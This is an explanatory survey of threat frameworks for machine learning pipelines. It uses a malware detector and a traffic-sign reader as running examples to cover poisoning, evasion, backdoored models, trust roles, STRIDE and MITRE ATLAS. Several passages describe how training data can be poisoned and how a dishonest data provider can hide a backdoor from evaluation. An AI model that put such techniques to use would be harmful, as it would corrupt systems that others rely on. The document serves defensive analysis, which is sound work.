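# Threat frameworks for machine learning pipelines: locating weak points in the model and its training data

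## Machine learning pipelines and what a threat model states

Machine learning is a way of making software from examples. A developer who wants to separate spam from ordinary mail can write the sorting rules by hand, or can collect a few hundred thousand messages, label each one as spam or not, and let an algorithm search for a rule that reproduces the labels, called a model. Hospitals, carmakers and security firms now act on the outputs of such models, which gives some people a reason to make the outputs wrong or to gain access to the data behind them. A threat framework lists the places where an attacker can touch the system, and the defender uses it to state what the attacker wants, can do and knows.

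Researchers had studied attacks on spam filters and intrusion detectors for years before Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) tried to bring the subject under one threat model in *SoK*. (The letters stand for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey common in computer security.) Their framework covers the whole pipeline, from data collection through training and deployment to the action somebody takes on the model's output. They say earlier work had looked at the learning algorithm in isolation. Their 2018 revision leaves out the preprint's section on learning theory. NIST, the US standards agency, has since issued its own taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). It attributes the new openings for attack to the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning systems, and reports that attackers have already exploited these openings under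 real-world conditions.

### A malware detector

Suppose a security company sells a malware detector. It gathers program files from its customers and from a public site where anyone can upload a suspicious file. It trains a model on these files and puts the model behind an interface, through which a customer sends a file over the network and gets back a probability that the file is malicious. Papernot and colleagues also used malware classification as their running example. In *EMBER2024*, a close counterpart in published research, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) assembled 3.2 million files that first appeared between September 2023 and December 2024 on VirusTotal, a site that scans each upload with about 70 antivirus products. They trained a detector on the files and released it as a benchmark.

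The detector's input x is a list of numbers, called features, that a program computes from the file. EMBER2024 has 2,568 features, which cover such things as the file's size, how often each byte value occurs, whether any of 76 telltale text patterns appear, and the details of the digital signature. This conversion matters for security because an attacker has to produce a working program and cannot simply write down numbers that would fool the model. For this reason, Cavallaro and De Cristofaro (2023), in *Security and Privacy of AI*, call a change that exists only in the numbers an unrealistic threat.

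Each training file also needs a label y, the answer that the model should give: 1 for malicious, 0 for benign. Three million files are too many to inspect by hand, so Joyce and colleagues used the antivirus products' most recent verdicts on VirusTotal, collected at least 90 days after each file's first upload. For files that looked benign, they also required a repeat scan at least 30 days after that upload. They labelled a file benign if no product flagged it and malicious if five or more unrelated products did, and they discarded doubtful cases. The labels therefore come from other software's verdicts on files that strangers chose to upload.

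### Training and inference

A model is a function h_θ(x) that takes the features x and returns a prediction. Its parameters, θ, are the numbers set during training. The EMBER2024 detector adds up the scores of 500 decision trees, so θ specifies which feature each branch tests, the cut-off for that test and how much each leaf adds to the total. Changing θ can therefore change the score a file gets.

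Training uses a loss, ℓ(h_θ(x), y), to measure how bad a prediction is. A common choice is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. This loss is largest when the model is confident in a wrong label. For a malicious file, the loss is about 0.11 if the model gave the label "malicious" a probability of 0.9, and about 2.30 if it gave that label a probability of 0.1.

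What the company would like to minimise is the expected loss over every file that its customers will ever send. Write D for the probability distribution from which files and their labels come. The expected loss is then

r(h) = E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼D [ ℓ(h(x), y) ].

Nobody knows D. The company has only its sample of n labelled files, so it minimises the average loss on those:

r̂(h) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ).

This is called empirical risk minimisation, and Papernot and colleagues describe all supervised learning (learning from labelled examples) as a version of it. After training, the company freezes θ and computes h_θ(x) for files that were not in the training data, a step called inference.

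Developers hold back a test set to find out whether the model learned something general or only memorised its examples. Joyce and colleagues trained on the first 52 weeks of files and tested on the last 12. With the threshold set so that 1% of benign files triggered an alarm, their detector caught 94.48% of the malicious files. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) still gives that figure for the benchmark.

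### The same-distribution assumption

The 94.48% figure describes files from the autumn of 2024. It is a forecast only if we assume that the files customers send later come from the same distribution as the training and test files. Statisticians call examples independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) when each is drawn separately from the same distribution D.

A great deal rests on this. The standard theoretical guarantee, from the "probably approximately correct" or PAC model of learning, states that

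P( |r(h*) − r(ĥ)| ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where h* is the best function available to the learner and ĥ is the one that training found. In words: given enough examples, and an algorithm that comes close to minimising the average loss on them, the trained model is very probably almost as good as the best one. "Good" here means low expected loss under D, the same D that supplied the training data. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) adds that cross-validation, the usual way of estimating accuracy by repeatedly holding back part of the data, depends on the assumption as well. For computer files *Arms Race in Adversarial Malware Detection* (2020) describes it as a strong one.

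A malware detector can fail without any attacker, since software changes. The EMBER2024 detector performed well on files from the twelve weeks after its training data ended. It did worse on 2,709 malicious files from 75 families that were absent from training. The size of the drop is hard to judge because Joyce and colleagues mixed these files with 303,000 benign ones, and their measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, tends to fall when malware is rare.

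An attacker can deliberately make the assumption fail at either end of the pipeline. The first way, called poisoning, is to change the distribution behind the training data. Our company takes in files from a public site, so anyone who uploads files there can influence what the model learns, and the model then minimises its loss on a D that no longer matches what customers send. Outsiders do reach such collections. AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, records a case in which somebody flooded a virus-sharing platform with machine-altered variants of one ransomware program.

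The second way is to change the distribution at inference without altering training or the learned parameters θ. For example, a malware author rewrites a program until the detector no longer flags it. This attack is called evasion, and the rewritten file is an adversarial example. The attacker chooses the distribution of submitted files after the company has finished training the model.

Papernot and colleagues claim in the 2016 preprint that most attacks fit this picture of a shifted D. That seems right for attacks that aim to cause wrong outputs. The picture fits less well when the attacker only wants to learn something, such as whether a given file was in the training set, because ordinary queries may be enough for that and the model can answer all of them correctly.

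### Average accuracy and the worst case

If the detector is wrong about every file of some peculiar kind, and such files make up one in a million of those drawn from D, these errors add 0.0001 of a percentage point to the error rate. No test set of ordinary size would show them. The PAC guarantee also allows them, since it concerns only the expected loss. In the extreme case, described by Papernot and colleagues, a model can score 100% and still be wrong throughout regions to which D gives zero probability.

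For an honest user this hardly matters. For an attacker it is an invitation, because the attacker does not draw files from D. Let A be the set of inputs that the attacker is able to submit. What counts is then closer to

max over x in A of ℓ(h(x), y),

the worst loss anywhere in A, however rare that input is under D. For a malware author A is enormous. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, point out that such an author controls the entire file and is bound only to keep the malicious part working.

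An attacker often doesn't have to search far for an input that the model misclassifies. The EMBER2024 test set holds 303,000 malicious files, and a detection rate of 94.48% means that roughly 16,700 of them got through. Each is a successful attack that required no knowledge of machine learning. Gilmer and colleagues call this the "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary, unaltered inputs until the model misclassifies one. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, notes that it breaks the independence part of the i.i.d. assumption. Someone who has found one mistake can send it repeatedly, so a detector with a 5% miss rate on average can have a 100% miss rate on the files that one gang sends out this month. This is easy because the model's parameters are frozen, so *A Research Agenda* (2019) proposes studying models that keep changing after deployment.

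Joyce and colleagues set aside 6,315 malicious files that every antivirus product on VirusTotal had missed at first, to test a detector on hard cases. When one malicious and one benign file are picked at random, the detector gives the benign one the higher score about 0.3% of the time on the ordinary test set (0.5% by another figure in the same paper) and 4.6% of the time on the hard files, or nine to fifteen times as often. The area under the precision-recall curve, which Joyce and colleagues treat as the better guide, drops much further, from 0.9971 to 0.5722. Part of that drop, though, comes from malware making up half of the first set and 2% of the second. The hard files had slipped past other products but weren't built to beat this detector, so a file written against the model itself could be harder still.

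Lowering a model's average error does not reliably protect it from attackers. Gilmer and colleagues cite an experiment on an artificial high-dimensional dataset in which an attacker could reliably find errors even though the model failed on fewer than one in 100 million random inputs. Error rate and vulnerability were tightly linked mathematically in that experiment, but this link has not been shown to hold for natural images, let alone for program files.

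Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper with Gilmer, dissents from part of it in a passage under his own name. In his view the sheer quantity of errors is mostly beside the point. A defender should ask whether the errors are easy to find, whether they repeat, and whether different models share them. He also thinks it as unrealistic to assume that an attacker is always present as to assume that one never is. If attackers supply a share q of the inputs, the error rate to minimise is

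(1 − q) × (error on ordinary inputs) + q × (error under attack).

Goodfellow applies this to image classifiers and finds that one defended model, which was less accurate on clean images, beat the undefended one only if at least 7.1% of inputs were hostile. He measured the error under attack with one attack algorithm, and a better algorithm would change that threshold. The calculation gives a different result for the malware detector than for a photo app, because every malicious file has an author, who can test it against the detector before releasing it if they have access to the interface.

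### What "secure" means

All of this depends on A, q and what the attacker has seen, none of which is a property of the model. A threat model specifies them by stating the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, so that anyone can judge security against that statement. The attack surface is the set of points in the pipeline that the attacker can read or influence. For the detector, it includes the public upload site, the query interface and, if the attacker is an employee, perhaps the file that stores θ.

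Security engineers classify attackers' goals by which of three properties of a system they violate, and Papernot and colleagues apply the same properties to machine learning. Confidentiality covers the model's structure, parameters and data, so a rival violates it by copying the detector through its interface. An attacker violates integrity by getting the model to produce outputs of the attacker's choosing, as when ransomware passes for a text editor. Availability is lost when legitimate users can no longer get meaningful outputs, for instance because poisoned training data has made the detector flag half of all ordinary software and customers have switched it off. Papernot and colleagues observe that availability makes little sense for a model on its own and has to be judged for the system around it.

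A written threat model can be short. In *Mate! Are You Really Aware?* (2021), a study of how malware detectors hold up under attack, the attacker's goal is to get malware past a detector. The attacker cannot touch the training data or the detector's code, and knows everything about one machine learning detector but nothing about how the detectors under attack work internally. If a detector withstood this attacker, that would be meaningful evidence of robustness, but it would not show how the detector handles poisoning, which the threat model excludes, or an attacker who has stolen its parameters.

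Without such terms, the word "secure" has no meaning. An attacker with unlimited control of the training data can make the learner produce any function, as Papernot and colleagues note, so no detector can withstand that attacker. Any detector is secure if the attacker can do nothing. A detector that flags every file cannot be evaded, but it is useless because it also flags every harmless file. Gilmer and colleagues therefore ask that a threat model be non-trivial, meaning that no practical attack and no practical defence wins every time under its rules. Even among non-trivial threat models, the same detector can be secure under one and insecure under another. A detector that works well inside a company that scans its own mail may work poorly once the company lets outsiders submit as many files as they like.

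## Mapping the attack surface from data collection to action

A defender writing a threat model has to know which points of the system an attacker can reach. Papernot and colleagues start from a diagram of a running system that begins and ends outside the computer. A sensor records something that happens in the world, software turns the recording into features, the model computes an output from them, and a person or a machine acts on that output. They fill in the diagram for a car that reads traffic signs and for a network intrusion detector, a program that watches network traffic for signs of a break-in.

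| Stage | Traffic-sign reader | Network intrusion detector |
|---|---|---|
| Object or event in the world | Traffic sign | Traffic sent by an intruder |
| Sensor | Camera | Packet capture on a network card |
| Digital representation | JPEG image | Log of captured packets |
| Features, after pre-processing | Array of numbers between 0 and 1 | Packet headers and data about each connection |
| Model | Image classifier | Traffic model |
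| Output | Probability of each kind of sign | Probability of an attack |
| Action | The car brakes | Part of the network shuts down |

### From the road sign to the brakes

The traffic sign is easy to reach because it stands beside a public road. By 2020 researchers had made stickers that cause image models to misread road signs. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) also describes an attack in which a projector cast false images of stop signs, pedestrians and lane markings onto and around a road, making a self-driving car stop or leave its lane. The intrusion detector's input is network traffic, which the intruder writes but does not fully control. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) notes that routers along the way may alter the packets or change the order in which they arrive.

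Later stages cannot recover what the sensor misses. A packet capture records only the traffic that passes its network card, so an intruder who moves between two machines elsewhere on the network never appears in the log.

Once the picture is a JPEG file, anyone who can write to the file can replace the whole picture. Evtimov and colleagues stress that this kind of access makes an attack much easier. A customer of a cloud image service can set every pixel directly, while someone attacking a car has to build or project an object, which takes equipment and skill and works less reliably. In their video experiments, physical adversarial objects came close to fooling the model in some frames and failed badly in others.

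Pre-processing then turns the file into features. If the car's software shrinks each photograph by keeping every eighth pixel in each direction, only one pixel in 64 reaches the model, and an attacker who can edit the file needs to change only the pixels that are kept. The intrusion detector's features leave out the contents of the packets, so an intrusion with ordinary headers and harmful contents will pass without the attacker having to fool the model. The 2016 preprint by Papernot and colleagues lists data processing among the things an attacker can manipulate. The corresponding sentence in the 2018 paper mentions only data collection, the model and the outputs, although the diagram keeps the pre-processing step.

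At the model stage, the target is the file that stores the parameters θ. An attacker who can write to it can make the model compute anything, and one who can only read it can look for the model's mistakes in private. The output needs protection too. Suppose the intrusion detector assigns some traffic an attack probability of 0.83, and another program raises an alarm when the probability exceeds 0.8. An attacker who raises that threshold to 0.9 prevents the alarm without affecting the model's accuracy.

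Attackers can often see a system's actions and learn from them. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) note in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* that a system that answers "Request denied" lets an attacker send repeated probes and work out which inputs it accepts. Sometimes the attacker wants the action itself. The 2010 paper describes a hypothetical merchant who wants an intrusion detector to block a competitor's customers. A detector that can shut down part of the network is even more useful to such an attacker, because anyone who forges convincing attack traffic can get the defender to cut off its own users.

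### Training and online retraining

An auditor who looked only at the running system described above would miss how its parameters were learned. According to the 2016 preprint, training data may include features that are unavailable once the model is in use. Papernot and colleagues count collecting and checking this data as a separate attack surface.

What an attacker can do there depends on the kind of learning. The sign reader needs labelled photographs. If the developers label them carefully, an attacker can contribute photographs but cannot choose their labels. An intrusion detector may be trained without labels. Its developers record a few weeks of supposedly normal traffic and fit a model to it, so everyone who uses the network in those weeks contributes training data. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by acting and collecting rewards, an attacker can modify the environment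 where the program practises.

Developers can train a model once and freeze it, or they can keep updating its parameters θ as new data comes in (online learning). Retraining lets the model keep up with normal traffic, which changes as people install new software. But it also means that inputs submitted for classification later become training data, so an attacker can change the parameters by submitting inputs, without breaking into the system. Barreno and colleagues warned in 2006 that online learning may make such attacks simpler and that gradual ones may be hard to detect.

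Their 2010 paper gives the example of a spam filter that retrains periodically. A spammer who plans to send the message "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" first sends the harmless "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that looks only at single words cannot tell the two apart. If it trains on the harmless version as legitimate mail, it is more likely to let the advertisement through. The spammer has to make sure that the filter retrains before the campaign starts. Words strongly associated with spam would also be harder to get into the training data as legitimate mail.

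Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), whose paper *Adversarial Machine Learning* shares its title with the later NIST taxonomy, report an experiment on a retrained traffic detector. The detector used principal component analysis to find the few directions in which the traffic on a network's links varied most. It treated variation along those directions as normal and looked for anomalies in the rest. The attacker planned to flood one route later, so they added junk traffic to it while the detector was collecting training data. This raised the variance on the route and tilted the "normal" directions towards it, making a large flood there harder to distinguish from ordinary variation.

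The gradual version of the attack, called "boiling frog" poisoning, increases the junk by a fixed proportion every week. At 5% or 15% a week, the detector missed many more floods within a few weeks. At 1% or 2%, the same result took many weeks, but the attack was stealthier. The volume of junk doubles in about 14 weeks at 5% and about 70 weeks at 1%, so a defender who compares each week only with the previous one sees little change. The detector is simple by present standards, but poisoning still works on neural networks, and Duddu, He and colleagues (2026) used it as a routine step in the experiments for *SoK: Colluding Adversaries in Machine Learning Pipelines*.

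### Earlier taxonomies centred on the learner

Before 2016, researchers usually classified attacks on machine learning systems using a scheme from Barreno and colleagues. Their 2006 paper, which uses an intrusion detector as its running example, places every attack on three axes.

*Influence* describes whether the attacker can affect training. A causative attack affects training through the training data, while an exploratory attack exploits or probes the finished model without affecting training.

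*Security violation* describes the type of harm an attack causes. Integrity attacks get hostile inputs accepted as harmless. Availability attacks cause so many errors, whether false positives or false negatives, that people can no longer use the system.

Barreno and colleagues treat *specificity* as a continuous scale, from targeted attacks, aimed at one input or a few, to indiscriminate ones, in which the attacker accepts any success.

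The 2010 paper has eight classes of attack because each of its three axes takes two values. The watch advertisement is a causative integrity attack. It is targeted if the spammer needs that particular message to get through, and indiscriminate if any one of many variants will do. A spammer who mixes ordinary words into messages that the filter will learn as spam is mounting a causative availability attack, because the filter will then block ordinary mail. Disguising spam to get it past a filter that has already been trained is an exploratory integrity attack. Huang and colleagues later raised the number of classes to twelve by adding a third kind of violation, privacy, for attackers who use a model's responses to learn confidential facts about its training data.

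The taxonomy also gives the rules of a game. In the version of Huang and colleagues, the defender picks a learning algorithm H and the attacker picks two procedures, A(train) and A(eval), for corrupting data. Then

f ← H(D(train)), where A(train) has contaminated D(train),

and the defender compares f(x) with the true label y for each example in D(eval), which A(eval) has contaminated. In an exploratory attack A(train) does nothing. This is precise enough to reason about, and the distinction between causative and exploratory attacks survives in nearly every later framework.

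But the attacker can intervene at only two places, both of them datasets. Barreno and colleagues wrote in 2006 that they would not discuss how network events become data points for the learner. That was a sensible simplification for studying learning algorithms, but it hides a good deal from a defender. Projecting a stop sign onto a road, overwriting a JPEG file and altering the array of numbers made from it are all exploratory integrity attacks, yet a defender would prevent each in a quite different way. The attacker who moves the alarm setting from 0.8 to 0.9 does not fit the framework at all, because f has made no mistake.

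Papernot and colleagues claim to have looked beyond the learning algorithm. Their diagram does so, but the claim slightly overstates the gap, since earlier researchers knew about routers, labelling and other practical conditions. Those researchers treated them as limits on what an attacker could do to the data, whereas the pipeline diagram presents each as a place that somebody has to guard. The rest of the survey departs less from earlier work, because most of the attacks it discusses still work through the training data or the model's inputs.

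### Who can reach each point

A list of places is of limited use without a list of people. The 2018 version therefore inserts a trust model between the attack surface and the attacker's capabilities, where the preprint went straight from one to the other. Papernot and colleagues distinguish four classes of actor and illustrate them with a company that uses face recognition for logging in:

- Data owners own or look after the data and the environment in which the system runs. Here that is the company's IT department.
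- System providers build the system and its algorithms, like the vendor of the login software.
- Consumers use the service, as the company's employees do.
- Outsiders have some access to the system or can influence its inputs. They may be other users, or adversaries inside the company.

The defender marks each actor as trusted, untrusted or partially trusted. A partially trusted actor is trusted to do, or not do, certain things. These assumptions form the trust model. Papernot and colleagues do not recommend a particular trust model, and they doubt that anyone could draw up a set of good ones for all systems.

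Four classes is a small number for a modern system, which a company typically builds from other people's data, code and models. Duddu and colleagues use eight roles. They define a "data owner" as somebody who supplies data for training or evaluation, which is not what the term means in the 2018 paper.

| Role | Contribution | What a dishonest holder of the role could do |
|---|---|---|
| Data owner | Shares raw data | Add poisoned records |
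| Data provider | Turns raw data into training and test sets | Add poisoned records |
| Code provider | Supplies libraries for training and evaluation | Insert code that changes the model's behaviour |
| Model provider | Supplies an architecture or a pre-trained model | Supply a model with a backdoor |
| Model trainer | Trains or fine-tunes the model | Tamper with the training configuration |
| Model owner | Evaluates the model and passes it on for deployment | Alter the model |
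| Service provider | Runs the model for clients | Extract facts about the training data, or deploy an altered model |
| Client | Sends inputs and receives outputs | Submit adversarial examples, copy the model, or extract facts about the training data |

The split matters because the code provider is often not the company building the system. Under the 2018 scheme, a company that builds its own intrusion detector is its own system provider, and it naturally marks itself as trusted. Yet its engineers will almost certainly use code that strangers wrote, from a library such as PyTorch or a public repository. Duddu and colleagues point out that a code provider can change a model's behaviour with no access to the training data. Malicious code could, for instance, compute the loss wrongly for certain kinds of input. Training would then produce bad parameters even if every record and label were correct,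 and inspecting the data would not reveal the problem.

Another weak point of this sort in the table is that the data provider prepares both the training set and the test set that the model owner uses to evaluate the model. A dishonest data provider can plant a backdoor in the training set and keep its trigger out of the test set, so that the evaluation doesn't reveal the backdoor. The model owner can make this harder by collecting some test data independently.

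The table's eight roles leave gaps, such as the lack of a separate role for whoever supplies labels. In the malware dataset of Joyce and colleagues, for example, the labels came from antivirus vendors' verdicts. Under that dataset's labelling rules, a single vendor could have kept chosen harmless programs out of the training data by falsely flagging each one as malware. Duddu and colleagues checked their scheme against published attacks, so it probably fits attacks that researchers have already studied better than those they haven't. They allow for adding roles, and are also interested in the separate problem of what happens when holders of different roles cooperate.

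### Components, threat categories and recorded techniques

Security analysts have other ways to draw up such a list. An intrusion detector might retrain every week, rely on a public code library and be able to shut down part of the network.

One method is to examine the system component by component. Gary McGraw and colleagues at the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, a US research group, did this in *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (2020), dividing a generic system into nine components and listing 78 risks. In 2024 the institute published a similar analysis of large language models. Evaluation is one of the nine components but has no box in Papernot and colleagues' diagram. An analyst using the Berryville list would therefore probably ask whether the detector's test traffic is so similar to its training traffic that a good score means little. The ten risks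 that McGraw and colleagues rank highest include overfitting and poor reproducibility, which can both occur without an attacker. The method's weakness is that an analyst cannot tell from a generic list of components who can reach them in this company, or which of the 78 risks deserve attention first.

STRIDE, which Microsoft engineers devised for ordinary software, organizes the analysis by type of threat. The analyst draws the system's data flows and checks each part for six threats: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. For the intrusion detector, this would probably reveal the unprotected parameter file and the forged traffic that triggers a shutdown. Repudiation is a useful category because nothing in the pipeline diagram points to it. If the company keeps no record of where each week's training traffic came from, it cannot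 trace a poisoning attack to its source.

STRIDE is harder to apply to the boiling frog attack. Every junk packet comes from a legitimate user of the network, nobody has altered a file, and no account has gained improper privileges. An analyst could classify the attack as tampering only if they already knew that the model learns from traffic. In *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE* (2022), Mauri and Damiani addressed this by redefining the security properties that correspond to STRIDE's six threat categories for machine learning assets such as datasets and models. The adapted method still depends on the analyst knowing how each asset can fail.

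MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, organises its catalogue ATLAS around what attackers do. ATLAS lists tactics, which are the attacker's aims at each step, and techniques for achieving them. CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*, a glossary entry on a security training site, lists 16 tactics in the current release, which it dates to 27 May 2026. The catalogue is growing fast. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) counted 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques in version 5.0.0, and Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* gives 84 and 56 for November 2025. EC-Council, a certification body, counts 170 techniques. If that figure includes sub-techniques, as it probably does, the total has risen from 112 to 140 to 170.

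ATLAS would show what an attacker does before touching the intrusion detector, which no diagram of the system contains. Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025) describe in *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* how attackers search the victim's technical blogs and preprints and obtain ready-made attack tools. This might matter to a company that has published its detector's design. ATLAS also helps set priorities, because MITRE now grades each technique by the evidence for its use. The lowest grade, "feasible", means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. Cunningham (2026) reports from MITRE that users can now filter the catalogue by these grades.

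A catalogue of known techniques cannot contain a weakness peculiar to one company's system, and it lags behind the research. Foundjem and colleagues collected 93 threats: 26 from ATLAS, 12 from a database of AI incidents and 55 from the literature. They report several that ATLAS lacked, including attacks that steal commercial language models through their interfaces. These findings need some caution because they used a language model to extract the threats from more than 300 articles, and their summary counts GPT-2, a transformer, among the convolutional networks. MITRE has also extended ATLAS since. Still, ATLAS grew by about half after version 5.0.0, so it was evidently incomplete then, and there is no reason to think it is complete now.

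These methods overlap less than one might expect, so a defender with enough time would use at least two. The pipeline with its roles is a good place to start because the defender has to draw the actual system. The defender can then use the Berryville list and ATLAS to check for anything the drawing left out.

### Weaknesses between the models

Evtimov and colleagues object to how researchers had studied machine learning security. Most of them work at Microsoft Research, and they had full access to deployed systems with millions of users. The literature is full of adversarial examples, in which an attacker makes tiny changes to an image's pixels, but they did not think these were a significant concern for such systems. Most real attackers cannot make such changes, and they don't need to keep their changes small. Unsophisticated attacks were more likely and just as hard to defend against.

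Their most interesting finding is that vulnerabilities often came from the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models. Suppose two models each catch 90% of hostile inputs and their errors are independent. If the code blocks an input when either model flags it, 1% of hostile inputs get through. If it blocks an input only when both models flag it, 19% get through. The models are the same in both cases, and making them somewhat more accurate would not fix the second design. An attacker can do more damage than these figures suggest by designing inputs to fool both models at once, because the models' errors are then no longer independent.

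In other cases, one model acted on the output of another. When the earlier model let an invalid input through, the later ones received data their developers had not planned for. A hostile input could then compromise the full system. Even a merely strange input made later components behave in undefined ways, which revealed information that helped an attacker search for a more effective input.

The pipeline view answers much of this objection. The projector attack belongs to the first stage of the diagram and the replaced image file to the third, so a defender who goes through the stages will find both without thinking about tiny changes to pixels. Papernot and colleagues also state in the 2018 version that a secure model is not enough for a secure environment.

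The diagram, however, shows only one model, in a straight line. Suppose the company with the malware detector adds a first model that guesses each file's type and sends only the files that look like programs on to the detector. The detector then never scores malware that the first model mistakes for a document. If a defender draws a separate pipeline for each model, both will look sound, because the rule that connects them appears in neither. To find the flaw, the defender has to draw both models in one diagram, with an arrow for every output that becomes another component's input, and treat the code at each connection as part of the attack surface.

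Huang and colleagues recount an attack that shows the problem is older than deep learning. Autograph, a system that wrote rules for blocking computer worms, first flagged machines that seemed infected because they were scanning the network, then derived blocking rules from the traffic those machines sent. Chung and Mok devised an attack in which a machine scans the network so that Autograph flags it, then sends packets resembling legitimate requests to some service. Autograph learns a rule that blocks everyone from the service. Both stages of the system work as intended, but an outsider can use the first to choose the training data for the second.

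Some flaws are not specific to one stage of the pipeline. Foundjem and colleagues examined 854 machine learning code repositories and found that the most common vulnerabilities were denial of service, poor input checking and buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. These are ordinary software bugs. One of them in the code that opens JPEG files could give an attacker control of the car's computer, and therefore of every later stage. A defender can use the pipeline to trace how far such a bug reaches, but will find it with the usual methods of software security.

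Papernot and colleagues call the security of the model a *necessary* condition for the security of its environment. Evtimov and colleagues disagree, because they think engineers can build a reasonably secure system around a vulnerable model, as they routinely do with other unreliable components. They report that attackers seldom succeeded at the first attempt, even with complete knowledge of the software and the model's parameters, and argue that a system that stops responding after several suspicious inputs would make attacks much harder. But they do not name the systems or say how many attempts an attack took, so the claim is hard to check. The argument is more convincing for a login system, which can lock an account after a few failures, than for a malware detector that anyone can install and test in private.

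## Classifying attackers by goal, access and knowledge

A threat model has to describe the attacker's position closely enough for two people to agree on whether a given attack falls within it. Attackers of a login system and of an installed malware detector, for example, are in very different positions, even if the models inside the two systems are equally easy to fool. Papernot and colleagues divide attackers' goals into four kinds and rank attackers by their access and knowledge.

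### Four goals in two pairs

The 2018 version adds privacy to confidentiality, integrity and availability in the list of properties that an attacker may violate. Papernot and colleagues observe that the four properties form two pairs. Attacks on integrity and availability target the model's outputs, often by the same methods, while attacks on confidentiality and privacy expose something about the model or its data.

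Whether a leak breaches confidentiality or privacy depends on who distrusts whom. A company that sells market predictions wants to keep its model's parameters confidential because it does not trust its customers with them. Patients who send records to a diagnostic service may want to keep them confidential from the company that runs it and private from its other users. One attack can breach both. Models memorise some of their training data, so a rival who copies a medical model may also get pieces of patients' records. The most limited privacy attack, membership inference, only establishes whether a person's record was in the training data. Other attackers fill in the missing fields of a record they partly know, or recover training data outright.

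Attackers who target integrity also vary in ambition. An intruder may only need to lower a detector's confidence below the alarm threshold, while someone attacking a car may want it to misread a traffic sign and accelerate. An attacker who poisons the training data of the car's vision model can violate either integrity or availability, with the same access and much the same technique. The attack violates integrity if the model then misreads one kind of sign, and availability if the model behaves erratically on every road and the owner gives up on the car.

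Availability is ill defined for a model alone because a model is a function, and nothing in its mathematical definition marks an output as unavailable. Suppose an attacker uses images that make a self-driving car stop immediately. The vision model still responds promptly, so at the level of the model the attacker has only caused wrong outputs, which is an integrity violation. However, the owner can no longer use the car, and drivers stuck behind it lose the use of the road, which no property of the model describes.

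Vassilev and colleagues list "energy-latency" attacks, in which the attacker submits inputs that make a neural network run slowly or use a lot of energy. An engineer can measure these effects without looking at the rest of the system. Whether a delay harms availability depends on the service, however, because the NIST taxonomy defines availability as other users' timely and reliable access. A half-second delay could be fatal in braking but wouldn't matter for sorting old mail.

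### Two rankings of capability

Papernot and colleagues also rank attackers by capability, once for training and once for inference.

| From weakest to strongest | During training | During inference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the training data | Reach the model only through the surrounding pipeline |
| 2 | Inject new records | Query the model directly |
| 3 | Modify existing records | Know the architecture |
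| 4 | Corrupt the learning logic | Know the parameters |
| 5 | | Know both architecture and parameters |

At inference, attackers at levels 1 and 2 have black-box access and the rest have white-box access. (The architecture is the model's design, for instance how many layers a neural network has and how they connect.)

In a ranking like this, a defence that stops the attacker at one level is guaranteed to stop everyone below only if each attacker can do everything that the weaker ones can, and often they cannot.

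In the training column, an attacker who can inject data may not be able to read the rest of it. For example, anyone can upload a file to the public site that feeds a malware detector without seeing the other files in the collection. Modifying usually includes injecting, since a person who can overwrite stored records can normally add some. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) discusses an exception, a program that predicts which software vulnerabilities criminals will exploit, partly from tweets. An attacker cannot add a vulnerability to the training set, but can post tweets that change the features of those already in it. Someone who corrupts the learning logic can make training produce any model, but may never see a training record if they do it by slipping bad code into a public library.

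The training column therefore ranks attackers only roughly by how much damage they can do to the model, because it leaves out how many records they can affect. For example, an attacker who can modify one record ranks above one who can inject a million.

In the middle of the inference column, there is also a level of access that does not include the one before it. Someone who can set the model's input numbers directly can try anything a camera might have delivered, so direct queries include whatever a pipeline-only attacker could learn about the model's mistakes. Knowing the architecture does not necessarily include the ability to query the model. A rival who has read a company's paper about its intrusion detector knows the design but may have no way to send the detector a packet. The parameters do not strictly include the architecture either, since a list of numbers does not show how to combine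 them, although a saved model file usually reveals both. An attacker with both can run a private copy and query it without limit, but may still have to stand in front of a camera to affect the live system.

### The grid of inference attacks

Papernot and colleagues address this problem by separating knowledge from access in a grid of published attacks on trained models. Each row describes an attacker and each column a goal. The version below merges some columns and gives the number of works they placed in each cell.

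| Knowledge | Access to the model | Has training data | Make the model err | Learn about the training data | Copy the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | Full | No | 7 | 2 | – |
| White-box | Through the pipeline only | No | 3 | – | – |
| Black-box | Inputs and full outputs | No | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Black-box | Inputs only | Yes | 3 | – | 1 |
| Black-box | Inputs only | No | 3 | – | – |
| Black-box | Through the pipeline only | No | 1 | – | – |

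The heading "Inputs only" is slightly misleading. One attack in those rows trains a surrogate model on inputs that the target has labelled, so the attacker sees the target's labels. The heading seems to mean that the attacker gets the final label without the probabilities behind it.

Sharif and colleagues, for example, printed patterns on the frames of glasses so that a face recognition model would misidentify the wearer. They used knowledge of the model to design the patterns, which makes the attack white-box. The wearer could influence the model only by standing in front of its camera, so access was through the pipeline. The attack did not use the training data. Its goal was to make the model err, which the original grid divides into two columns, one for any wrong answer and one for an answer the attacker chooses. The glasses attack belongs in both, although impersonating a chosen person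 worked less well. This attacker is near the top of the inference ranking in knowledge and at the bottom in access, so no single level describes them.

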